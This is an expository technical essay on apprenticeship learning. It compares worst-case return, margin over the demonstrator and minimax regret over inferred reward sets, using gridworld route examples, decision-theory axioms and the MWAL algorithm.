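# Worst-case return and minimax regret over inferred reward sets in apprenticeship learning

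## Reward sets and three rules for choosing a policy

Apprenticeship learning is the problem of learning to act well by watching another agent act, without seeing the reward that measures success. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver weighs considerations such as speed, following distance, the nearness of pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. Few drivers could put an exact number on each of these, so demonstrating the balance is much easier than writing it down. The agent being watched is the demonstrator. Many papers call it the expert, though nothing guarantees that it is good at the task. The agent that must then choose its own behaviour is the apprentice. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from observed behaviour.

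That inference usually yields a set of candidate rewards, and the apprentice has to choose a policy without knowing which candidate is true. It can choose cautiously in three ways. It can maximise its lowest return over the set, maximise its lowest return relative to the demonstrator's, or minimise its largest shortfall from the best policy available under each candidate.

### Policies and feature expectations

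The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ below 1, and a reward function. A policy π specifies either one action for the agent in each state or probabilities for several. Its return is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of the same reward now.

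Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features: R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the feature values in state s and w lists the reward weights. The apprentice knows φ but not w. Because the sum is linear, the weights come out in front of the expectation, and the return of a policy is w·μ(π), with

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The vector μ(π) is called the feature expectations of π. Syed and Schapire call this name somewhat misleading in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, because the entries are expected discounted totals. Two policies with the same μ earn the same return under every w, so the apprentice can treat a policy as a point in feature space. The demonstrator's point is μ_E, which the apprentice estimates by averaging discounted feature totals over the recorded runs.

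The linearity assumption still allows any table of rewards if each state-action pair has its own feature. Then μ(π) gives the discounted frequency with which π visits each pair.

Suppose a cleaning robot starts in a hallway. At its first step it can go to the kitchen or the study and remain there, or it can stay in the hallway for good. One feature is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and a second is 1 in the study and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen policy's discounted total for the kitchen feature is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so its feature expectations are (9, 0). The study policy's are (0, 9), and the hallway policy's are (0, 0). If the true weights are (0.7, 0.3), the three returns are 6.3, 2.7 and 0.

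### Why many rewards survive the evidence

Suppose the demonstrator goes to the kitchen and the apprentice knows for certain that this is optimal. The evidence then fits every pair of weights in which the kitchen weight is non-negative and at least as large as the study weight, including (0.7, 0.3), (7, 3), (1, −50) and (0, 0). Watching the demonstrator make more trips to the kitchen rules out none of them. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, an observation that *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) traces to Stuart Russell in 1998.

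Every policy is optimal under the all-zero reward, so that reward fits any behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and treated this kind of degeneracy as a key issue. A reward that is the same for every state and action is just as uninformative. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give a more general reason for the ambiguity, which is that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

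Some of the alternatives are harder to spot, such as those produced by potential shaping. This operation gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the run starts and not on what the agent does. Potential shaping can therefore make a table of rewards look quite different without changing the ranking of any two policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the transformations that each type of evidence cannot rule out. Under nearly all common models of demonstrator behaviour, demonstrations cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

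States that the demonstrator never enters leave a different kind of gap. If the demonstrator could have reached a state but stayed away, the reward there cannot be high enough to justify going, though it may be arbitrarily low. If the demonstrator could not have reached the state, its behaviour does not limit the reward there in either direction. For example, if the cellar in the robot's house was locked, recordings from upstairs cannot show whether cleaning it would be very good or very bad.

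Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, an apprentice needs only enough information for its purpose. If it knows the demonstrator's policy in every state, and knows that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability, all the surviving rewards have the same optimal policies, and the apprentice can use any of them in that environment. The assumption that every optimal action is taken also rules out the zero reward if the demonstrator leaves even one action unused. It is a strong assumption, however, since real demonstrations cover only some of the states and contain mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that the simple models linking reward to behaviour never match human conduct exactly.

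### Ways of building the set

The reward set, written W below, contains every reward, or every weight vector, that the apprentice still considers possible. If the apprentice takes the demonstrator to be optimal, W contains all w with

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) give this definition for general rewards in *Reward Compatibility* and call the set the feasible set. Each condition is linear in w, so the set is convex. It is also a cone, because it contains every positive multiple of each w in it.

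A more forgiving version grants the demonstrator some slack, ε, and requires only that

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) − ε for every policy π.

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) builds its sets this way and also considers a proportional version, in which the demonstrator earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best return. With several demonstrators, possibly in different environments, each adds its own conditions, and W is the set that satisfies them all. Lazzati and colleagues generalize to a demonstrator whose shortfall lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. A positive L usefully excludes the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal and the demonstrator's shortfall is therefore zero.

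Slack means little until the scale of the reward is fixed, because shrinking any weight vector far enough brings every policy within ε of optimal. Without normalization, W therefore contains a scaled-down copy of every reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid this by considering only non-negative rewards that sum to one over all state-action pairs. Applied to the robot's two weights, the same normalization reduces the optimal-demonstrator set to a segment where the kitchen weight ranges from 0.5 to 1. A slack of 1.8 widens that range to 0.4 to 1. Kim and colleagues note that normalization removes the zero reward but not the constant one, and they need additional techniques to steer their method away from it.

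Someone also has to supply the slack ε, and Kim and colleagues assume that the declared value does not exclude the true reward. If a demonstrator is clumsier than ε allows, the true reward may lie outside W, and a guarantee about the worst case in W would then not cover it. Raising ε protects against that error but makes W larger.

Prior knowledge can define a reward set without any demonstration. Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows the sign of every weight. A designer who knows that collisions are bad can define the feature as the absence of a collision, so that more of every feature is better. W is then the set of all weight vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. If the signs are unknown, the designer can include each feature and its negation, along with a feature that is always zero. But if the apprentice's return is then measured relative to the demonstrator's,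 any departure from μ_E counts as a loss under some weight vector, so the safest choice is to match the demonstrator on every feature.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses an upper and a lower bound on the reward of each state and action. A user can supply these bounds directly or tighten them by answering questions of the form "is this reward at least b?". The method accepts any bounded set described by linear inequalities, including inequalities that come from observed behaviour, so one set can combine bounds and demonstrations.

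### Three objectives, three adversaries

Whichever rule an apprentice uses, it has no reason to choose a policy if another does at least as well under every reward in W and better under some. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes this principle as close to universally accepted, and adds that there is no clearly best way to choose among the remaining options. An apprentice with a probability distribution over w could maximize its average return. The rules that follow are for an apprentice that has no such distribution or does not trust the one it has.

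The maximin rule chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return:

max over π of [ min over w in W of w·μ(π) ].

Worst-case return can be read as a game in which the apprentice announces a policy and an adversary then picks the reward in W under which that policy earns least. The adversary may pick a reward under which every policy earns little, even if no other policy would have done better.

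The second rule replaces the return with the margin over the demonstrator, which is the apprentice's return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward:

max over π of [ min over w in W of w·(μ(π) − μ_E) ].

Here the adversary chooses the reward that minimizes the apprentice's return minus the demonstrator's. The apprentice can keep this difference at zero by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations, so the value of the game is never negative. Syed and Schapire show that it can be positive. When the signs of the weights are known, a policy that collects more of every feature than the demonstrator does is better under every reward in the set. They also obtain the maximin rule from the same algorithm by setting μ_E to zero, which is equivalent to comparing the apprentice with a demonstrator whose return is always zero.

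Minimax regret takes the best available policy as its standard. The regret of π under w is the highest return that any policy could earn under w, minus the return of π. The rule makes the largest regret as small as possible:

min over π of [ max over w in W of ( max over π′ of w·μ(π′) − w·μ(π) ) ].

This adversary picks a reward and a rival policy π′, which shows the return the apprentice could have achieved under that reward. Regan and Boutilier call the pair witnesses. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no policy would have beaten it by more than δ, whichever reward in W is the true one.

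Two of these criteria are much older than apprenticeship learning. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) recounts that Abraham Wald treated a decision under uncertainty as a zero-sum game and protected the decision maker against the worst outcome. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) reports that Leonard Savage thought this too conservative. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Savage suggested minimax regret, though Regan and Boutilier remark that he did not endorse it.

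The ambiguities described earlier affect the rules differently. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, including the demonstrator's and the best one, so it changes worst-case return but not margins or regrets. Under the worst-case rule, the adversary may therefore choose a reward with a low constant against every policy, even if that reward gives no information about how to behave. Potential shaping has the same effect because it also shifts all returns equally.

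The zero reward damages maximin more directly. In the example of the robot whose demonstrator goes to the kitchen, let W contain all weights between −1 and 1 that make this optimal. Going to the kitchen has a worst-case return of 0 because W includes the zero reward. Staying in the hallway also has a worst-case return of 0, so maximin cannot distinguish cleaning the kitchen from doing nothing. Under the weights (1, 0), though, the hallway policy returns 9 less than the demonstrator's policy and has a regret of 9, so both of the other rules reject it. Normalizing the weights breaks the tie, because going to the kitchen then guarantees a return of at least 4.5. Part of maximin's apparent weakness therefore comes from the reward set, and unbounded sets cause further problems.

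Maximum regret is harder to compute than worst-case return or margin. For a fixed policy, return and margin are linear in w, so the adversary solves a linear problem over a convex set. Huang and colleagues use this to prove that the maximin policy can be computed in polynomial time whenever the MDP can be solved in polynomial time. Regret also includes a maximum over rival policies, so Regan and Boutilier solve a mixed integer program, with a binary variable for every state-action pair, each time they need the adversary's reply.

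### Why the apprentice may need to randomize

Randomizing can help considerably when an adversary chooses the reward, although it gains nothing when the reward is known, because some deterministic policy is then always optimal. Suppose the robot knows only that its two weights are non-negative and sum to one. If it always goes to the kitchen, or always to the study, the adversary puts all the weight on the other room and the return is 0. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin at the start to choose a room, its feature expectations are (4.5, 4.5), and its expected return is 4.5 whatever the weights are. Choosing by coin toss also reduces maximum regret from 9 to 4.5.

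In Abbeel and Ng's general construction, the apprentice draws one policy from a list at the start of a run and follows it throughout. The apprentice's feature expectations are then the average of the listed policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy. Mixing therefore fills in the space between the feature expectations of deterministic policies. Huang and colleagues compute their maximin solution as a point in that space, then convert it into a mixture of policies that are each optimal for some weight vector. Randomization also allows Syed and Schapire to use von Neumann's minimax theorem, under which the value of such a game stays the same if the adversary moves first.

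The protection holds only on average over the draw. In any single run, the robot earns nothing if it ends up in the worthless room. Syed and Schapire observe that at least one policy in their mixture must meet the guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the true weights, so the apprentice cannot identify it beforehand.

### Two quantities that share a name

Margin over the demonstrator and regret against the optimum are different quantities, although papers call both "regret". Some use "baseline regret" for the objective built on the margin. Under any one reward, a simple identity connects them:

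regret of π = regret of the demonstrator − margin of π.

Margin and regret can differ sharply when the demonstrator is poor. If the demonstrator goes to the kitchen when the true weights are (0, 1), an apprentice that copies it has a margin of zero, which looks acceptable, but a regret of 9, the highest possible in this example. Regret is never negative, whereas the margin is positive whenever the apprentice outperforms the demonstrator.

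How much the two objectives can differ depends on how the apprentice built W. The slack condition requires the demonstrator's regret to be at most ε under every reward in the set. If a policy's worst-case margin is m, its maximum regret therefore lies between −m and ε − m, so the two rules nearly agree when ε is small. A set based only on signs or bounds gives no such assurance, because it doesn't limit the demonstrator's regret.

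At ε = 0, the choice of rule hardly matters if the apprentice acts in the environment where it watched the demonstrator. The demonstrator's policy then earns at least as much as any other under every reward in W. It therefore has the highest attainable worst-case return and zero regret. Its margin is also zero, and no policy has a positive one, so copying the demonstrator is optimal under all three rules. The rules can lead to different policies when the demonstrator may be suboptimal (ε > 0), even with only two routes to choose between. They can also do so when the reward set is based on something other than the demonstrator's optimality, or when the target environment, where the apprentice has to act, differs from the one where it watched the demonstrator.

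## A choice between two routes

Huang and colleagues show how much the rules can differ using a gridworld, a map of squares, with only two routes. The demonstrator takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward, w1, and 70 under another, w2. The bottom route earns 90 under both. The top route is therefore better under w1, and under w2 it earns 20 less than the bottom route, which is within the slack ε of 25. The reward set thus includes both rewards and every weighted average of them, and here W consists of exactly those averages. Because return and margin are linear in the reward and regret is convex, the apprentice can find the worst case by checking only w1 and w2.

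Let p be the probability that the apprentice takes the top route. Its return is 90 + 10p under w1 and 90 − 20p under w2. The worst-case return is therefore 90 − 20p, which is highest at p = 0, so under maximin the apprentice takes the bottom route and is guaranteed 90. The margin over the demonstrator is −10(1 − p) under w1 and 20(1 − p) under w2. The worst-case margin is the one under w1, which is highest at p = 1, so under the margin rule the apprentice takes the top route. Regret is 10(1 − p) under w1 and 20p under w2. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal, and minimax regret gives p = 1/3.

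| Policy | Return under w1 | Return under w2 | Worst-case return | Worst-case margin | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| Top with probability 1/3 | 93.33 | 83.33 | 83.33 | −6.67 | 6.67 |

Huang and colleagues prefer the bottom route because its guaranteed return is 20 higher, which is a good reason for anyone who cares about the guarantee. But the bottom route returns 10 less than the other if w1 is the true reward, and the example gives no independent basis for weighing that loss against the gain of 20 under w2.

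The one-third mixture is a case of a more general formula. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who assigns patients to treatments A and B, knowing only that their average outcomes lie between L_A and U_A and between L_B and U_B. If either treatment could be the better one, minimax regret assigns B to the fraction

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

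If the top route is A, with a return between 70 and 100, and the bottom route is B, with a return of always 90, the fraction assigned to B is 20/30. Manski argues for dividing the patients because giving everyone the same treatment risks the full loss from one kind of error, while dividing them makes both kinds of error but keeps each smaller. A planner with many patients gets the average result, whereas an apprentice that makes one trip gets it only in expectation.

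A planner using maximin in Manski's problem does not divide the patients. Both treatments can have their lowest outcomes at once, so the planner picks the treatment whose lowest outcome is higher. The maximin policy randomized in the robot's house because the reward that was worst for one room was best for the other.

*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023), a study of how to learn treatment rules from unrepresentative data, compares the same three objectives and calls the margin "gain". It notes that minimax regret often leads to a randomized policy, then considers only deterministic ones. Under that restriction, an apprentice using minimax regret would take the bottom route, whose largest regret is 10, compared with 20 for the top. Maximin also selects the bottom route, but it does so by comparing worst-case returns rather than regrets.

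### Changing the slack

Each average of the two rewards gives some share λ to w2. The top route earns 100 − 30λ under that average and the bottom route earns 90, so the top route is better when λ is below 1/3. Above 1/3, the demonstrator earns 30λ − 10 less than the bottom route would, so a slack of ε admits every λ up to (10 + ε)/30. With ε = 0, the set ends at λ = 1/3, where the routes tie. The set reaches w2 itself at ε = 20, so any more slack, including the 25 in the original example, adds nothing.

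At the far end of W, the top route earns 90 − ε, so a maximin apprentice stops following the demonstrator's route as soon as ε exceeds 0. The largest regret is ε for the top route and 10 for the bottom route. A minimax-regret apprentice therefore takes the top route with probability 10/(10 + ε), and its largest regret is 10ε/(10 + ε).

| Slack ε | Maximin choice | Margin choice | Minimax regret: probability of top | Largest regret of that mixture |
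|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tie | top | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | bottom | top | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | bottom | top | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 10 | bottom | top | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 20 | bottom | top | 0.33 | 6.67 |

Maximin is least attractive in the row for ε = 1, where taking the bottom route raises the worst-case return from 89 to 90 but loses 10 if w1 is true. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski reports that Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can leave people acting as though in complete ignorance, however much relevant evidence they collect. Similarly, cutting the slack from 20 to 1 removes most of the rewards that favour the bottom route, yet maximin still selects it. One practical benefit is that a designer who is sure the slack is positive does not have to estimate it accurately.

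The minimax-regret policy takes the top route with probability equal to the share of the segment W on which that route is better. Its probability of departing from the demonstrator's route therefore grows only as fast as the share of W on which the demonstrator's route is worse.

The margin rule never leaves the top route, for a reason that extends well beyond this example. If W is convex, closed and bounded, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives

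max over π of [ min over w in W of w·(μ(π) − μ_E) ] = min over w in W of [ max over π of w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ].

The right-hand side is the demonstrator's smallest regret over W. If the demonstrator is optimal under at least one reward in W, that regret is zero, no policy can guarantee a positive margin, and copying the demonstrator solves the problem. Adding slack only enlarges W, so it cannot remove that reward. The margin rule can guarantee an improvement only if the demonstrator is suboptimal under every reward in W, which is possible with Syed and Schapire's sign-based sets.

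### Why the rules agree when the demonstrator is optimal

At ε = 0, an apprentice in an unchanged environment can solve all three problems by copying the demonstrator. This follows directly for margin and regret, because copying makes both zero and no policy can do better. The argument for worst-case return takes one more step.

Let w_E be the reward in W under which the demonstrator earns least. Any other policy π satisfies

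min over w in W of w·μ(π) ≤ w_E·μ(π) ≤ w_E·μ_E.

The second inequality holds because the demonstrator is optimal under w_E. The last term is the demonstrator's worst-case return, so π's worst-case return cannot be higher.

In this case, the margin and regret rules have the same solutions, namely the policies that get as much return as the demonstrator under every reward in W. Maximin can have additional solutions. On the two routes at ε = 0, top and bottom both have a worst-case return of 90, so maximin ranks them equally even though top is better for every λ below 1/3. An apprentice that first discards dominated policies would avoid the bottom route.

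With slack, the proof fails because w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) no longer holds for every reward in W. It also fails in a new environment, even if the demonstrator was optimal in the old one. Suppose the apprentice learned the ε = 0 set on the original map, and roadworks then lower the top route's return under w2 from 70 to 40. Over the rewards in W, the top route now returns between 80 and 100, while the bottom route still returns 90. A maximin apprentice takes the bottom route, a minimax-regret apprentice chooses by tossing a fair coin, and an apprentice that copies the demonstrator's route takes the top.

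Missing data can also prevent the apprentice from simply copying the policy that the proof recommends. A few recordings give only an estimate of μ_E, and they may not show what the demonstrator would do in states it never entered.

### The zero point of each reward

If we subtract 50 from every return under w1, the top route earns 50 and the bottom route 40, while the returns under w2 stay at 70 and 90. The top route is still better by 10 under w1 and worse by 20 under w2, so every margin and regret is unchanged. The demonstrator's shortfall under each average of the rewards is also unchanged, so its behaviour gives no evidence of the subtraction. But maximin switches to the top route, because its lowest return is now 50 and the bottom route's is 40.

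Smaller subtractions produce intermediate results. If c is the amount subtracted, maximin takes the top route with probability c/30 for c between 0 and 30, and always takes it for larger c. Some values of c reproduce other rules exactly:

| Amount subtracted under w1 | Quantity that is now equal under w1 and w2 | Maximin's probability of top | Rule with the same answer on the original returns |
|---|---|---|---|
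| 0 | bottom route's return (90) | 0 | maximin |
| 10 | best available return (90) | 1/3 | minimax regret |
| 20 | lowest available return (70) | 2/3 | maximin joy |
| 30 | demonstrator's return (70) | 1 | margin over the demonstrator |

Maximin joy measures each policy's return relative to that of the worst available policy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, treat it as the counterpart of minimax regret. The row for 10 is consistent with Manski's remark in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that maximin and minimax regret coincide when the best achievable result is the same in every state. In general, minimax regret is maximin applied after shifting returns so that the best return under each reward is zero. The margin rule also applies maximin to shifted returns, but sets the demonstrator's return to zero. Much of the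 dispute over the rules is therefore about which return should count as zero under each reward.

A learner cannot recover that level from behaviour or comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points this out for the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers one option to another. Adding a constant to the reward leaves those probabilities unchanged, so a learner can recover only differences in reward. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives two sets of parameters that imply identical comparison probabilities but different absolute utilities for a baseline option. Using worst-case return with such data therefore requires another source for the level.

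Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a practical version of the problem. A planner is deciding how much electricity generation to build, and in one scenario the country heats its homes with hydrogen. The hydrogen infrastructure in that scenario costs the same whatever the planner builds. That cost could still determine which option has the lowest worst-case cost, but it cancels out of every regret. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.3429, and minimizing the largest regret gave 0.3286, about 4 percent less. This modest advantage depends on treating the scenarios as equally likely.

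TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) call the property that maximin lacks "bonus invariance". Under this principle, adding the same bonus or penalty to every option in one state should not change the choice. This is persuasive when the constant only reflects how someone wrote down the reward, but less so when the absolute level of return matters. If returns are sums of money and a business fails below 60, a penalty of 50 under w1 matters a great deal, and the apprentice has good reason to concentrate on that case.

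Even then, the standard axioms for maximin may not single it out. After the subtraction of 50, both routes earn less under w1 than either does under w2. Puppe and Schlag show that when the possible payoffs in bad states all lie below those in good states, a rule that ignores the bad states and ranks options by their lowest payoff in the good ones also satisfies the axioms.

### The scale of each reward

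Multiplying every return under every reward by the same positive number does not change the choice made under any of the three rules, but rescaling only one reward can. If the returns under w1 are halved, top earns 50 and bottom 45. Maximin then switches to the top route, which now has the higher worst-case return, 50 against 45. Minimax regret shifts toward the bottom route. The regret of that route under w1 falls from 10 to 5, so the probability of taking top drops from 1/3 to 1/5.

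The margin rule still chooses the top route here, because top remains the best choice under w1 at any positive scale. Rescaling can change the rule's choice when the demonstrator is worse. Suppose the demonstrator had taken a slow road worth 60 under both rewards, and the apprentice knew from other sources that the true reward was an average of w1 and w2. The top route's margins would be 40 under w1 and 10 under w2, and the bottom route's would be 30 under both, so the rule would choose the bottom. Halving all returns under w1 reduces the w1 margins to 20 for the top route and 15 for the bottom. The rule then takes the top route with probability 0.6 and guarantees a margin of 18.

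Measuring regret or margin therefore removes the arbitrary constant in each reward but leaves the relative scale of the rewards arbitrary. Puppe and Schlag make a related point about minimax regret and maximin joy, which compare payoffs within a state but still require payoffs to be comparable across states. A demonstrator's optimal behaviour cannot determine the relative scale, but the slack partly constrains it. The limit of 25 is in units of reward, so doubling w2 would raise the demonstrator's shortfall under w2 to 40 and exclude w2 from the set.

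Normalization fixes the scale by a convention that can affect the result. If the designer divides each reward by the gap between its best and worst routes, both gaps become 1, and the minimax-regret policy chooses each route with probability 1/2. This treats a mistake under w1 as being as serious as a mistake under w2, although on the original numbers the mistake under w2 lost twice as much reward.

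### A third route that nobody takes

A third route now opens, worth 124 under w1 and 0 under w2. The demonstrator's shortfall under w1 becomes 24, still within the slack of 25, so W does not change. We also assume that the apprentice must choose a single route.

| Route | Regret under w1 | Regret under w2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Bottom | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| New | 0 | 90 | 90 |

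With only two routes, minimax regret selected the bottom one, whose largest regret was 10. Adding the third route changes the selection to the top one, even though the new route has by far the highest maximum regret and the apprentice never uses it. Worst-case return still selects the bottom route, and the margin rule still selects the top one.

If the apprentice can randomize, it takes the 124 route about 4 percent of the time and the top route otherwise, so the new route no longer goes unused. A route worth 105 under w1 and 0 under w2 shows the effect more clearly. The best mixture never uses it, yet adding it raises the probability of taking the top route from 1/3 to 1/2.

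Decision theorists call the violated principle independence of irrelevant alternatives. The TU Delft slides state it as "row adjunction": when an option is added, a method must either choose that option or keep its previous choice. Herman Chernoff considered the violation a serious defect in 1954. In the passage Manski quotes in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Chernoff imagines removing an undesirable strategy and seeing the choice among the others change. Manski objects that Chernoff gives no reason beyond his own sense of what a reasonable criterion should do.

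Later work gives more concrete reasons. Anderson and Zachary show that any option that is uniquely the cheapest in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice once someone adds a suitably designed alternative. A firm bidding for a contract could exploit this by submitting an extra proposal it does not expect to win. In another of their examples, a planner can build any combination of projects X, Y and Z. Minimax regret selects only Y when Z is available, but both X and Y when Z is not. They also construct three options that form a cycle when compared in pairs, with each beating the next. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that no single preference order can represent a regret minimizer's choices across different menus. Maximin does not have this problem, because a policy's worst-case return does not depend on which other policies are available.

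The first defence of minimax regret is that this effect is limited. An added option can change the choice among the existing ones only if it is strictly better than all of them under at least one reward, so a third route worth 99 under w1 and 0 under w2 would have no influence. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts as an axiom the weaker requirement that options which are never strictly optimal must not affect the choice among the others, and calls it independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this requirement also protects minimax regret from the decoy effect, in which adding an option plainly worse than an existing one changes people's choice. Manski adds that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, so the added route cannot lead the apprentice to a policy that another one equals or beats under every reward.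 He also cites Amartya Sen's argument that the merits of a criterion cannot be settled by such axioms without considering the context of the decision. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and uses violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives to identify when a decision maker perceives ambiguity.

The objection has some force for the two original routes. The third route adds 24 to the regret of both top and bottom under w1, so the gap between them stays at 10 and their relative merits are unchanged. But the guarantee that Regan and Boutilier value in minimax regret covers every available policy. The new route beats the bottom one by 34 under w1, so a guarantee that left it out would be false. Anyone who wants that guarantee has to accept that the list of available policies matters, though someone who only wants to compare top with bottom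 has less reason to accept it.

Manipulation is also less of a danger for an apprentice than for a planner taking bids, because the apprentice's routes usually come from the environment. Problems are more likely to come from the designer's model. Adding a risky action to a robot's options, or leaving one out of the simulation, could change which of its ordinary actions it prefers.

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) pioneered the axiomatic study of criteria such as maximin and minimax regret, and Puppe and Schlag extend his results. They start from a common list of requirements, including a complete ranking, equal treatment of states and a preference for randomizing between equally good options. Among the rules that meet these requirements, maximin is the only one that also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and a limited form of invariance to constants. Minimax regret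 is the only one that combines full invariance with a weaker form of independence. Therefore, no rule that meets the common requirements can have both full invariance and full independence.

One way to avoid this problem is to assign probabilities to the rewards. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. The TU Delft slides favour the simplest version, which gives every state (here, every reward) equal weight. The choice then depends on how the designer lists the rewards. If w1 and w2 are listed once each, the bottom route has the higher average, 90 against 85. If the list contains three near-identical versions of w1, the top route has the higher average, 92.5.

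The available routes can also affect the apprentice's choice by changing the reward set. Suppose the third route had been worth 200 under w1 and the demonstrator could have taken it. The demonstrator's shortfall under w1 would then have been 100, far more than the slack allows, and W would keep only rewards with λ of at least 0.44. The bottom route is better than the top one under all of these rewards. Even under the margin rule, the apprentice would no longer copy the demonstrator. It would take the bottom route 85 percent of the time and the third route 15 percent, for a margin of 6.5 under every remaining reward. The unused route is evidence against w1, since a demonstrator with limited slack would not have passed up a return of 200. If the route opened only after the demonstration, the apprentice could not draw that inference, and w1 would stay in the set.

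## A driving simulator with good, reckless and absent demonstrators

On the two routes, the margin rule always sent the apprentice along the demonstrator's road. Abbeel and Ng follow the demonstrator more deliberately, by looking for a policy whose feature expectations match μ_E. If the Euclidean distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε and the weight vector has length at most 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

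|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The apprentice therefore earns nearly the same return as the demonstrator without knowing w. The inequality bounds the difference in both directions, so, as Syed and Schapire point out, an apprentice that learns from a bad demonstrator does almost as badly.

The apprentice searches for a matching policy by building a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every listed policy by the largest margin, then adds the optimal policy for those weights to the list. Once that margin is ε or less, some mixture of the listed policies matches μ_E to within ε. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes each weight vector as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from all the apprentice's attempts so far, and the next policy as an attempt to pass for the demonstrator.

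Abbeel and Ng tested this on a simulated highway where the car moves at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they picked a policy from each list by inspection, and each reproduced its style. The collision feature averaged 0.117 for the nasty demonstrator and 0.133 for its apprentice. The method has no built-in penalty for collisions, and the weight on them was +0.234 for the nasty policy and −0.077 for the nice one.

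### A game over the weights

Syed and Schapire supply that knowledge through the sign-based reward set introduced earlier, whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The margin w·(μ(π) − μ_E) is then a weighted average of the differences on the separate features, so the adversary can do no better than to put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice compares worst. The margin rule becomes

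max over π of [ min over features i of (μ_i(π) − μ_E,i) ].

The value of this game, v*, is never negative, because the apprentice can match the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire have to prove that it can, since their apprentice only mixes deterministic policies and the demonstrator may randomize within a run. They let the adversary choose w first, which von Neumann's minimax theorem permits. For any fixed w, some deterministic policy is optimal and therefore earns at least as much as the demonstrator.

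As the two-route example showed, v* equals the demonstrator's smallest regret over W, so it is positive exactly when no permitted weights make the demonstrator optimal. When v* is positive, some policy, possibly a mixture, beats the demonstrator on every feature. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) describe the extra v* as insurance against bad experts in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*.

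### Solving it with multiplicative weights

Written as a table, the game has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 4^100 such policies, or about 10^60. Syed and Schapire avoid writing the table out by adapting an algorithm of Freund and Schapire that adjusts the row weights a little at a time. They call the result MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. With k features and T rounds, it works as follows:

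1. Give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to obtain w.
3. Compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), and compute its feature expectations μ.
4. Score each feature by g_i = [(1 − γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2]/4, which lies between 0 and 1, and multiply its weight by β^(g_i), where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T policies have accumulated. At the start of each run, draw one of them with equal probability and follow it throughout.

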